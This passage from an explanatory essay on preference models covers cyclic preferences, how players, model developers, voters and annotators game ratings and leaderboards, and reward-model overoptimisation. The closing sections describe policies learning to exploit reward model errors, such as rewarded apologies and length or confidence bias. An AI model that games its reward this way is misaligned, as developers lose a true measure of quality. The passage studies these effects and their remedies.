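| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo favours the wrong program in two of the three match-ups, and mElo favours the right one in all three. But mElo used 24 numbers to describe 28 win rates, so its close fit is unsurprising. Results from Tang and colleagues show that vector scores also need more data than single scores. Vector scores don't solve the problem of copies either. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes that people can still manipulate mElo by adding copies of agents.

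The General Preference Model applies the same idea to language-model responses. A network gives each response a vector instead of a single score, and a formula like the one with the a and b terms above turns two vectors into a preference. The network processes each response only once, so comparing 16 responses with each other requires processing 16 texts, while a model that takes two responses together would have to process 120 pairs.

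*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with two numbers per response, this model cannot represent a cycle among A, B and C together with a fourth response, D, that is better than all three. D would have to lie on the same side of all three vectors, but vectors that form a cycle surround the centre of the circle. Adding dimensions solves this in some cases, but for any fixed number of dimensions there are cycles for which the model still cannot represent D.

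### Separating the ordered and cyclic parts

Huang and colleagues solve this by restoring the ordinary reward. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds a reward gap, which represents the overall order, to a vector term for cycles. If D's reward is far enough above the others, D beats all three whatever the vector term contributes. The network also uses the prompt to set the strength of the vector term, so it can be larger for prompts where preferences form cycles.

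The hybrid model improved on earlier models by 1.23% on RewardBench 2 when all of them used the small language model Gemma-2B-it. Since that benchmark rewards correct answers, the gain does not show that the model found cycles in human preferences. The experiments with cycles used synthetic data, which the researchers built from UltraFeedback by switching the criterion for choosing the better response.

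A developer can no longer rank responses by adding the two parts of the score together, because the cyclic part depends on which other response it is compared with. The theory behind the split also assumes that the response vectors spread evenly in all directions. A dataset full of near-copies would violate this assumption, and the model could then score part of a cycle as a difference in quality.

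### A policy that no rival beats on average

Nash learning from human feedback changes the goal of training instead of the score. It looks for the policy π whose worst result against any rival policy π′ is as good as possible:

choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

Here P is the probability that an annotator prefers a response from π to one from π′. In the example with three groups, a policy that always gives response A loses two thirds of its comparisons with one that always gives C. A policy that gives A, B and C equally often wins half of its comparisons with every other policy. Adding a copy of C does not change this result, since the two copies split C's one-third probability.

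Nash learning also gives the right answer in the example from Bertrand and colleagues. Player 1 beats each rival 60% of the time, so the method selects player 1, while Bradley-Terry scores would rank player 2 first. If one response beats all the others, Nash learning selects it, as a correct ranking would.

Huang and colleagues report the strongest results here for this style of training. They combined their hybrid model with a training method that starts with the ordered part of the preferences and gradually adds the cyclic part. With Gemma-2B-it as the base for the preference model, the policy reached a length-corrected win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and beat policies trained with Bradley-Terry or the General Preference Model. But those baselines also used a game-based training method, so the comparison does not show that Nash learning beats ordinary RLHF. Huang and colleagues also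 changed both the preference model and the training schedule, so it is hard to tell which one helped.

The method has practical drawbacks. It needs a model that predicts preferences between pairs of responses, and the policy has to train against opponents that change as it improves. Small changes in the win rates can also change the best mix abruptly. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which it jumps from an equal split between two agents to only one of them.

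An equal mix may not be what annotators want, either. In the example with three groups, it gives each annotator their least favourite response a third of the time. If the developer knows which group a user belongs to, a separate reward for each group would give every user their favourite. But the groups are hard to find. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise comparisons. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* recovers two orderings from pooled pairwise choices, but it assumes that the choices come from a mixture of Bradley-Terry models.

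### The case for keeping one score

A single score takes little compute, ranks any number of responses and is easy to use in training. The evidence so far gives developers little reason to abandon it by default. Vector scores did not improve predictions of the Arena votes, and the cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's judgements disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over instructions.

The choice of comparisons may matter more than the number of scores each model gets. Xu and colleagues compared every pair of models and fitted Bradley-Terry scores. The resulting ranking agreed better with human votes on Chatbot Arena than a ranking based on one fixed opponent. With a correction for length, Kendall's τ rose from 0.82 to 0.86. Comparing every pair and averaging the results reduced the effect of cycles while keeping a single score for each model.

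These results mostly concern averages over many prompts, but a reward model scores individual responses. A developer should therefore test for cycles on prompts where people judge responses by different criteria, such as requests for advice or creative writing.

### A test for stable cycles

1. **Choose the responses.** Pick a few hundred prompts and about six responses to each. Include responses of similar quality, where cycles are most likely, but remove near-copies. Collect judgements on all 15 pairs.

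2. **Collect repeated judgements.** Have each annotator judge every pair for a prompt, in random order and without seeing their earlier answers. Vary which response appears first, as *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) does when measuring cycles, and let annotators record ties. Keep the annotators' identities in the data, and repeat some of the comparisons on another day.

3. **Count each annotator's cycles.** For n responses, let w(i) be the number of comparisons that response i wins. Pokharel and colleagues use a formula from the statisticians Kendall and Smith:

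   cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6 − Σ w(i)(w(i) − 1) / 2

If six responses win 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons with each other, one response beats both others in 16 of the 20 possible groups of three, and the remaining 4 groups are cycles. Six responses can form at most 8 cycles, so the coefficient of consistency is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5, where 1 means no cycles. If some comparisons are tied or missing, we can calculate the share of cycles among the groups of three that don't contain them.

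4. **Estimate how many cycles noise would produce.** Fit Bradley-Terry scores to the judgements, simulate new results for the same pairs from the fitted probabilities, and count the cycles again. Repeat this a few hundred times. If the real count falls within the simulated range, there is no evidence of anything beyond noise.

5. **Confirm the majority cycles with new annotators.** With only three judgements per pair, responses of equal quality will show a majority cycle in 25% of groups by chance. Select the suspicious groups from the first set of judgements, then collect about 100 new judgements for each of their pairs. A two-to-one majority then has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so it is clearly above 50%. Count a cycle as stable only if all three majorities hold in the same direction as before. If they do not, but the log-odds around the triangle are clearly different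 from zero, the preferences may have a consistent order that one score cannot reproduce.

6. **Look for the cause.** If most annotators are consistent but their majorities form a cycle, the cycle comes from pooling people who disagree, and separate rewards for different groups may help. If the same annotators repeat the same cycle on another day, they are probably applying different criteria to different pairs.

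7. **Compare the models on held-out pairs.** Fit a single score and a vector or hybrid score to the same training data, and compare their log loss on pairs that neither has seen. Include pairs that the normal schedule rarely compares, since those exposed the wrong order in the example from Tang and colleagues. Keep the single score unless the richer model predicts better and some of the stable cycles involve the best responses. A cycle among poor responses matters little if annotators prefer another response to all of them.

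## Gaming by players, model developers and voters

Cycles and noisy votes can distort ratings even when everyone is honest. But high ratings bring invitations, publicity and customers, so some people try to raise ratings without getting better. A player can lose on purpose or pick convenient opponents, a company can publish only the best of many test scores, and a voter can misstate a preference. People who supply comparisons for a reward model have some of the same opportunities.

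### Losing on purpose

Glicko-2 and the rating system of Topcoder, a site that held programming contests, both track each player's volatility, which rises after erratic results and makes later rating changes larger. This helps a fast-improving player's rating catch up with their skill sooner. Ebtekar and Liu (2021) explain in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* that players can also gain by doing badly on purpose, because a bad result raises their volatility and the larger gains that follow can exceed the loss.

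Suppose a player would gain 20 points in each of the next ten contests by playing honestly, or 200 in total. If the player first loses a few contests on purpose, and this lowers the rating by 60 points but doubles the size of later changes, the same ten results add 400 points, and the player finishes 140 points higher than with honest play. In practice the gains shrink as the rating approaches the level of the player's results, so the trick works best for players whose ratings are far below the level at which they perform.

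*We broke Topcoder ratings* (EbTech, 2021), a post by Ebtekar on the contest site Codeforces, simulates how losing on purpose would have changed the rating of tourist, a leading competitor. Topcoder's formula gave him 3284 points for his real results. In the simulation, he competed normally for 45 contests, came last on purpose whenever his rating passed a threshold during the next 45, and competed normally for the final 15. He ended with 3807 points, 523 more than for his real results.

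Players found the same weakness in Pokémon Go, which used a version of Glicko-2. Bodwin and Zhang (2022) describe their method in *Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems*. The players first lost until the game matched them with much weaker opponents, whom they could beat or lose to at will. They then alternated wins and losses, which raised their volatility while their ratings stayed roughly level. A final run of wins raised their ratings far above where they had started.

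The simplest fix is to drop volatility. Many systems adopted it because it improved predictions, but *An Elo-based Rating System for Topcoder* (2019) reports that an Elo-based system tuned on past Topcoder results predicted contest rankings better.

### A rating that a better result never lowers

Ebtekar and Liu designed Elo-MMR, which still changes erratic players' ratings faster but never rewards a worse result. After each contest, it first computes a performance score, the rating at which a player's expected number of wins over the other entrants equals the actual number. The count includes a tie with the player's own previous rating, which the system treats as one win and one loss. This keeps the score finite for someone who beats everybody, as do the hypothetical draws that FIDE gives newcomers.

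Suppose a player rated 1500 competes against three others with the same rating. On the chess scale, finishing first gives a performance score of 1741, second 1570, third 1430 and last 1259. Overtaking an opponent turns a loss into a win, so a better place always gives a higher score.

The new rating is a kind of average of the player's past performance scores. Each score pulls the rating towards itself, and the pull grows with distance but then levels off, so one freak result cannot move the rating very far. A steady player's earlier scores lie close to the rating, so they strongly resist a change. An erratic player's earlier scores lie far from the rating on both sides, where their pull has nearly levelled off, so they resist a new result less. Old scores lose weight over time at a rate that does not depend on how good they were. In Topcoder and Glicko-2, by contrast, a bad result increases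 the effect of later ones.

From these facts Ebtekar and Liu prove that under Elo-MMR, if a player had placed higher in any past contest, with everything else unchanged, the player's current rating would be higher too. Elo-MMR also predicted results better than Codeforces' own system on the records of that site, with more than 300,000 rated users and about 1,000 contests. But the theorem assumes that the player enters the same contests and that everyone else performs the same, so it does not cover players who avoid difficult contests or collude with others.

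Similarly, in a batch Bradley-Terry fit, changing one of an item's losses to a win raises its score relative to every other item. This isn't guaranteed in a reward model, because the model uses the same weights to score every response. If a long answer wins a comparison, training may raise the scores of other long answers even more, and some of them can overtake the winner.

### Choosing opponents

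A player who always tries to win can still gain points by choosing whom to play. Bodwin and Zhang write the expected gain from a game as

expected gain = K × (true chance of winning − chance predicted from the ratings)

Take a player rated 1500 whose true strength is 1700, with K = 20, against opponents whose ratings are correct:

| Opponent | True chance | Predicted chance | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
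| 1100 | 97% | 91% | 1.2 |
| 1500 | 76% | 50% | 5.2 |
| 1600 | 64% | 36% | 5.6 |
| 2100 | 9% | 3% | 1.2 |

An underrated player gains the most points per game, on average, against an opponent rated halfway between the player's rating and true strength. An overrated player loses the most against such an opponent. For example, a player rated 1700 with a strength of 1500 loses 5.6 points on average against an opponent at 1600 but only 1.2 against one at 2100. Because ratings drift by chance and form varies from day to day, a player can keep an average rating above their strength by seeking close games when underrated and lopsided ones when overrated. Online games make this easy if they show a list of open challenges or let players leave a match without penalty after seeing the opponent's rating.

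Bodwin and Zhang asked whether a rating system could remove the incentive by making the expected gain the same against every correctly rated opponent. They studied systems that keep one number per player, use only the latest game to update it and give the winner exactly what the loser gives up. In such a system, they prove, K must be constant, and the chance of winning must have the form

P(x beats y) = β(x) − β(y) + ½

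where β is a function that rises with the rating. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, β can rise by at most ½ from the weakest player to the strongest. A 75% favourite needs a β that is ¼ higher than the opponent's, so two such steps use up the whole range. A chain of players in which each beats the one below 75% of the time can then have at most three members. In general the limit is 2p/(2p − 1) for a win rate of p, which allows six members at 60%.

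Describing chess requires a much longer chain of players, each with a 75% expected score against the next. That score corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points, so eight such players fit between FIDE's minimum rating of 1400 and the top of the list, at about 2840. No system of this kind can describe chess and also make players fully indifferent to which opponents they face.

The solution is to require indifference only among opponents rated reasonably close to the player. Bodwin and Zhang prove that this is possible for a chain of any length. If the system must also treat opponents alike when they are all misrated by the same amount, the chance of winning must rise linearly with the rating gap within that range. Suppose each rating point adds 0.1 percentage points, so that a lead of 100 gives a 60% chance. With K = 20, a player underrated by 200 then gains an average of 4 points per game against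 any correctly rated opponent within range.

Sonas had also proposed a straight line, in 2002, but because it fitted the games of strong players as well as Elo's curve did. When he later included weaker players, the curve fitted better than the line. A federation with players of every level would therefore lose some accuracy if it used a straight line to remove the incentive.

### Nakamura and the 400-point rule

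FIDE counted any rating gap above 400 points as 400, which limited the favourite's expected score to 92%. A grandmaster, with a K-factor of 10, therefore gained at least 0.8 points for any win, even against a beginner.

In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, ranked second in the world, entered the Louisiana and Iowa state championships because small local events were a quick way to play rated games. He needed 40 to be eligible for the Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title. As a side effect, he also gained rating points. Chess.com's *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) reports that he won all 11 of his games, against players rated no higher than 2250, and gained nine points, returning him to his peak of 2816.

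From 1 October FIDE removed the cap for players rated 2650 or more, about 70 grandmasters, and kept it for everyone else. FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, announced the change with the words "No more farming". It was the third change to the rule in three years.

Sonas checked both versions of the rule against real games, and Friedel (2025) reports his figures in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*. Between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated from 2600 to 2799 scored 192 points in 199 games against opponents rated below 2000. That is 96.5%, or about 12.5 points from 13 games. With the cap, the higher-rated player's expected score from 13 such games is 12, so a typical result gains 5 rating points. Without the cap, the expected score is 13 and the same result loses 5 points.

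The true rate lies between 92% and 100%, so the old rule was too generous and the new one is too harsh. The new rule also creates a jump at 2650, because a player just below that rating gains points from the same results that make a player just above it lose points. Sonas suggested a cap of 500 or 600 points for the top players, which would set the maximum expected score at 96% or 98%. With a 96% maximum, scoring 12.5 out of 13 would change a player's rating by only 0.2 points, so top players would have almost nothing to gain or lose by playing weak opponents.

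FIDE aimed its rule at one type of player, but the incentive to game the ratings came from a wrong prediction at one end of the scale. Correcting that prediction would have removed the incentive for everyone.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

A company that enters a language model on a leaderboard cannot choose the model's opponents, but it may be able to enter several versions and publish only the best score. Each version's score is its true quality plus an error. If ten versions are equally good and their errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the highest score is an overestimate unless all ten errors are negative. The chance of that is 0.5¹⁰, or one in 1,024.

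With two versions, the higher score equals their average plus half the distance between them. If the errors follow a normal curve with a standard error of s, that distance averages 1.13s, so the higher score is 0.56s too high on average. For more versions, the calculation starts from the chance that all N errors stay below a level t, which is the chance for one error raised to the power N. The excess grows ever more slowly with N:

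| Versions tested | Average excess | If s is 6.3 points | If s is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 10 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 13 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 14 | 25 |

A standard error of 6.3 points is what a model would have after 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents.

Versions usually differ in real quality as well. If the standard deviation is 20 points for their true scores and 11 for the errors, the top-scoring version of ten will appear about 35 points above the average. 27 points of that lead are real, and the other 8 are luck that new votes on the winner would remove.

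### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) accused Chatbot Arena of allowing this kind of selection. The paper studied about two million votes and 243 models, and found that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and keep the lower scores off the leaderboard. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 in early 2025.

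A simulation estimated how much a developer could raise a model's score by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. The paper's summary puts the gain at about 100 points from ten versions, but its detailed account gives about 50 points from 20. The first figure requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points, while the second requires only 27.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* made this its main objection, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores themselves. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points in the table above for 50 identical versions, so it looks about right for luck alone. The estimate leaves out the advantage of finding a version that really does better with Arena's voters. LMArena regards finding such a version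 as a service to developers and users, but Singh and colleagues consider it unfair when competitors submit only one version, because a company with weaker models on average can then outrank a stronger rival.

They also tested the effect on the real site. Two identical copies of a model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so the 17-point difference is only 1.1 times its standard error and could easily be chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. That difference is just over two standard errors, so voters probably did see the two versions differently.

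Companies whose models appear in more votes also see more of the prompts that voters write. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result does not measure a gain on the Arena itself. The result still suggests that a model can learn what a particular set of voters asks and likes without becoming better in general.

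Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each company to perhaps three versions at a time. LMArena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and allowed any company to test as many versions as capacity permitted. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. If LMArena adds the new votes to the old ones, they reduce the error but don't remove it. After 3,000 votes during testing and 2,000 afterwards, an excess of 11 points would still be 6.6. Computing the published score from the new votes alone would remove the excess.

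A developer who trains ten reward models and keeps the one with the best test accuracy makes the same mistake. With 2,000 test pairs and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the chosen model's measured accuracy may be up to 1.5 points too high. The overestimate is smaller if the models tend to fail on the same pairs. Choosing the model on one set of pairs and reporting its accuracy on another avoids the problem. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses inflates the reward in the same way, and training a policy against the score can inflate it much more.

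### How few votes can change first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searches for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model on a leaderboard. It estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to confirm the change, because trying every possible set would take far too long. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extends the method to votes switched from one model to the other.

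| Data | Comparisons | Removals that change first place | Reversals that change first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 3 |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 6 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 15 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 12 |
| Tennis, top players | 278 | 6 | 3 |
| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |

Neither search is certain to find the smallest set. Reversing a vote moves the scores at least as far as removing it, so reversing two of the human votes on Chatbot Arena would probably have been enough.

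Both influential votes there were upsets. GPT-4-1106-preview, in second place, had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and without those losses it moved ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Upsets matter most because the effect of removing a loss is proportional to the model's chance of winning before the vote. If a model has 5,000 votes with an average information of 0.2 each, removing a loss in a comparison it had a 95% chance of winning raises its score by about 0.17 Elo points. Two such removals add a third of a point, while the standard error of the score is 5.5 points.

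Two votes could therefore change the order only because the models were practically tied. The finding is a good reason to distrust announcing a single winner, but it does not show that a few votes can lift a mediocre model to the top. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that it took about 13 times as many changes, on average, for a lower-ranked model to lead by more than the confidence intervals of both models. Random changes, unlike targeted ones, hardly affected the ranking.

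MT-bench needed far more removals than the other leaderboards, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators. It also compares only six models, which leaves more room for a clear gap between first and second place. Rankings based on human and machine judgements were about equally fragile overall.

### Votes, prompts and entries that favour one model

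Real attackers can add far more than two votes. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million changed the top of the Chatbot Arena rankings. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared several forms of manipulation on about 100,000 archived Arena votes for 55 models, but did not test any on the live site.

Their explanation comes from the theory of elections. In a Borda count, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it. A Bradley-Terry fit produces the same ranking when all pairs meet equally often, because it then orders candidates by average win rate. Both methods let a third candidate affect the order of two others. A supporter of A who falsely votes for C over B lowers B's score and so helps A, even though A was not in that comparison.

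| Manipulation | Scale of the test | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| False votes | up to 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Prompts in an area where the model excels | up to 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Copies of a model that A beats and its rivals do not | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Copies and prompts together | both of the above | 45 places |

These are the most extreme cases. Extra copies usually moved a model by one to seven places, and the combined method moved only nine models by more than ten places. Ten thousand votes is also a lot in a dataset where the average model has about 3,600, although rises of two or three places took fewer than 2,000. Counting places can also exaggerate the effect, because the models that were easiest to move sat just below a tight cluster of rivals, and passing a whole cluster may take only a few points.

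Leaderboards with more votes are harder to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed to change a model's rank grows roughly in proportion to the number of real votes. At the same ratio of false to real votes, moving a model two or three places on a leaderboard with five million votes would take up to 100,000 false votes.

Operators can look for false votes by checking whether a voter's choices nearly always help the same model, since honest votes on unrelated models should help and harm any given model about equally often. Verified accounts make it harder for one person to cast many votes. Checking votes would not expose voters who choose prompts that favour a model, because they may answer every comparison honestly. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by language or subject and giving each group equal weight, however many votes it attracts.

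They tested harmonic weighting as a defence against copies. It multiplies wins by the model ranked r by 1/r, so that results near the bottom of the list count for less. With this weighting, the largest rise from extra copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average rise grew slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. The Pacific state of Nauru elects its parliament by a similar rule, and strategic behaviour seems far less effective there than in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count.

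### Annotators who misreport

Annotators can have similar motives if they care how the finished model behaves. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that lying can pay even under methods designed to be fair to people who disagree. One of them, MaxMin-RLHF, chooses the policy that is best for whichever annotator benefits least. Suppose there are two possible responses and two annotators:

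| Response | Value to annotator 1 | Value to annotator 2 | Lower value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

If both annotators are truthful, the method picks response a. But annotator 1 prefers b and can get it by falsely reporting a value of zero for a. The lower of the two values for a is then zero, so the method picks b. Annotator 1 gains 0.25 and annotator 2 loses 0.125. The rule protects whoever appears worst off, so people can gain by appearing worse off than they are. The example proves that misreporting can benefit an annotator, but it doesn't show how many annotators do it.

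Ordinary reward models, which pool everyone's choices, are also vulnerable to annotators who vote strategically. An annotator who wants chatbots to be brief may always pick the shorter answer, even when the longer one is clearly better, because the reward model will generalize that preference to other prompts. Suppose honest annotators prefer the shorter of two answers 40% of the time. If a share f of the labels comes from people who always choose the shorter one, the observed rate is 0.4(1 − f) + f, which passes 50% once f exceeds one sixth. Closely balanced preferences are the easiest to overturn, like the rankings of models at the top of the Arena. If the honest rate is 48%, fewer than 4% of the labels are enough.

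Combining annotators' scores by median instead of average limits how much one person can change the result by exaggerating. Suppose three annotators report that response A is better than B by 1, 0.5 and −1. The average is 0.17 and the median is 0.5, so both favour A. If the third annotator reports −4 instead, the average falls to −0.83 and favours B, while the median stays at 0.5. But the median also does not reflect how strongly the minority really feels, and it needs several judgements of the same pair, which most preference datasets lack.

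### Repairs for preference data

The developer of a reward model can prevent much of this by deciding which annotator judges which pair. Annotators who receive random pairs cannot look for comparisons that suit their purpose or flood the data with prompts from one area. They should also not know which model wrote a response. An annotator with a quota may skip difficult pairs, as Nakamura filled his quota of games with easy opponents, so the developer should record skipped pairs and give them to someone else.

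If the prompts or votes come from the public, giving equal weight to groups of prompts and removing near-copies of responses both carry over well from leaderboards to reward models. Harmonic weighting is a poor fit because it requires one ranked list of competitors, and responses to different prompts do not form one. It also weights each comparison according to which response won, so reward gaps would no longer correspond to the annotators' choice rates.

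The search for influential votes can serve as an audit. For a reward model whose last layer is a weighted sum of features z, removing one pair changes the weights by approximately

(1 − p) × H⁻¹ (z(rejected) − z(chosen))

where p is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice and H is the information matrix from the Laplace approximation. In the earlier example with a single feature and H = 21, removing a choice that the model gave a 28% chance shifts the weight by 0.034, compared with a standard error of 0.22. Adding up the shifts from all of one annotator's pairs shows how much the model depends on that person. Oyarhoseini and colleagues do the same for all the games of one competitor.

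The developer should send the most influential pairs to new annotators instead of deleting them. The formula picks out choices that the model rated as unlikely, and many of these will be honest judgements that correct its mistakes. Deleting them would make the model more confident in what it already predicts.

Two other improvements can create new opportunities for gaming. Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, which makes honest votes more informative but lets a dishonest voter claim certainty every time. A developer might also give more weight to annotators who usually agree with their colleagues. This weighting has the same flaw as volatility, because an annotator could earn a high weight on easy pairs and then use it on contested ones. Capping each annotator's total weight, and measuring agreement on difficult pairs as well as easy ones, would reduce what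 anyone could gain this way.

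## Training a model against the score

A policy can exploit a reward model without a motive or any comparisons to distort, both of which a dishonest annotator needs. The training algorithm makes every high-scoring response more likely, whether the response is good or merely overrated. A chess player must still win games, but the policy's responses are not judged again until the developer collects new comparisons.

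### How selection favours scoring errors

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 responses then scores 2.2 above average, but only 1.1 of that is quality. The best of 1,000 scores 4.6 above average, of which 2.3 is quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent, normally distributed errors, where V is a variance:

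quality gain = score gain × V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))

Under this rule, stronger selection exaggerates the improvement but never makes the responses worse.

A chess player who wins a game by luck can't expect to be lucky again in the next one, so the player's rating tends to fall back. A reward model, by contrast, gives the same text the same wrong score every time, and it usually makes similar errors on similar texts. Training against the score can therefore teach a model to keep producing text that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

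Here is an invented example with three kinds of response. Ordinary ones have a quality and a score of 0, and good ones have a quality and a score of 1. Responses with a needless apology have a quality of −1 but a score of 2. The developer trains the policy to maximise

average score − w × KL divergence from the starting policy

where w is the weight of the penalty for moving away. The best policy under this rule multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/w), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

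| Penalty weight w | Ordinary | Good | Apology | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89% | 10% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 72% | 22% | 6% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 1/2 | 41% | 34% | 25% | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 1/3 | 13% | 29% | 58% | 1.45 | −0.29 |
| 1/4 | 2% | 15% | 82% | 1.80 | −0.67 |

Mild training improves the policy. At a penalty weight of 1/2, the average score is seven times its starting value, but quality is back where it started. With weaker penalties, quality collapses. If the error on responses with apologies were random each time and averaged zero, those responses would score −1 on average and training would make them rarer.

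### The overoptimisation curve of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against those smaller models. They used the gold model's score as the true quality.

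They measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score R, relative to the start, followed one formula when they picked the best of n responses and another when they used reinforcement learning:

best of n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The constant α sets the initial rate of improvement, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. The best place to stop is where the slope of the gain is zero. For best-of-n selection, this is at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at 2.7 times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20 and disappears when it reaches 148.

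Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, then used it to correctly predict results up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could train against them for longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. For instance, if longer answers are always better within the data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

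### What later work has changed

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports overoptimisation in RLHF, in direct methods and in selection among finished responses.

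Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model with normally distributed quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. If p is 1, then 1,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of 7.6 and a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations. A million comparisons support a KL divergence of 14.5 and a gain of at most 5.4 standard deviations, so a thousand times as much data raises the maximum gain by only 38%.

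To test this, they trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model. The best achievable gain rose almost exactly with √(ln M), which explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest reward model. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the square root. They also ran these tests by selecting among responses from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence to reach the same gain, so a developer should not treat 7.6 as its stopping point.

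*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied judges that read two stories and write down which is better. The judges were used to train policies through online DPO, which repeatedly samples two responses from the policy and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on a fixed test set. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, judges that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak Elo rating under the same reference judge. Policies trained with these judges also lost less of their peak rating by the end of training, 60 points on average compared with 130 for policies trained with judges that reasoned first.

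Accuracy on a fixed set thus poorly predicts how well a reward model will work in training. One reasoning judge reached 79.2% accuracy partway through its own training and 82.3% at the end, but the earlier version trained a better policy. The comparison between reasoning and immediate judges does not show that reasoning is harmful, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, and the reference judge resembled the immediate judges in model family and format. When Raychev and colleagues had a different judge compare 80 pairs of stories, the policies trained by immediate judges won 42, which is too close to half to show which policies were better.

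### Length, confidence and style

Favoring longer responses was the first widely documented error of this kind in RLHF. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that longer responses accounted for most of the increase in reward, and that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from RLHF.

Correcting a single bias can push the policy towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token, a word or piece of a word. They ran each setting four times:

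| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

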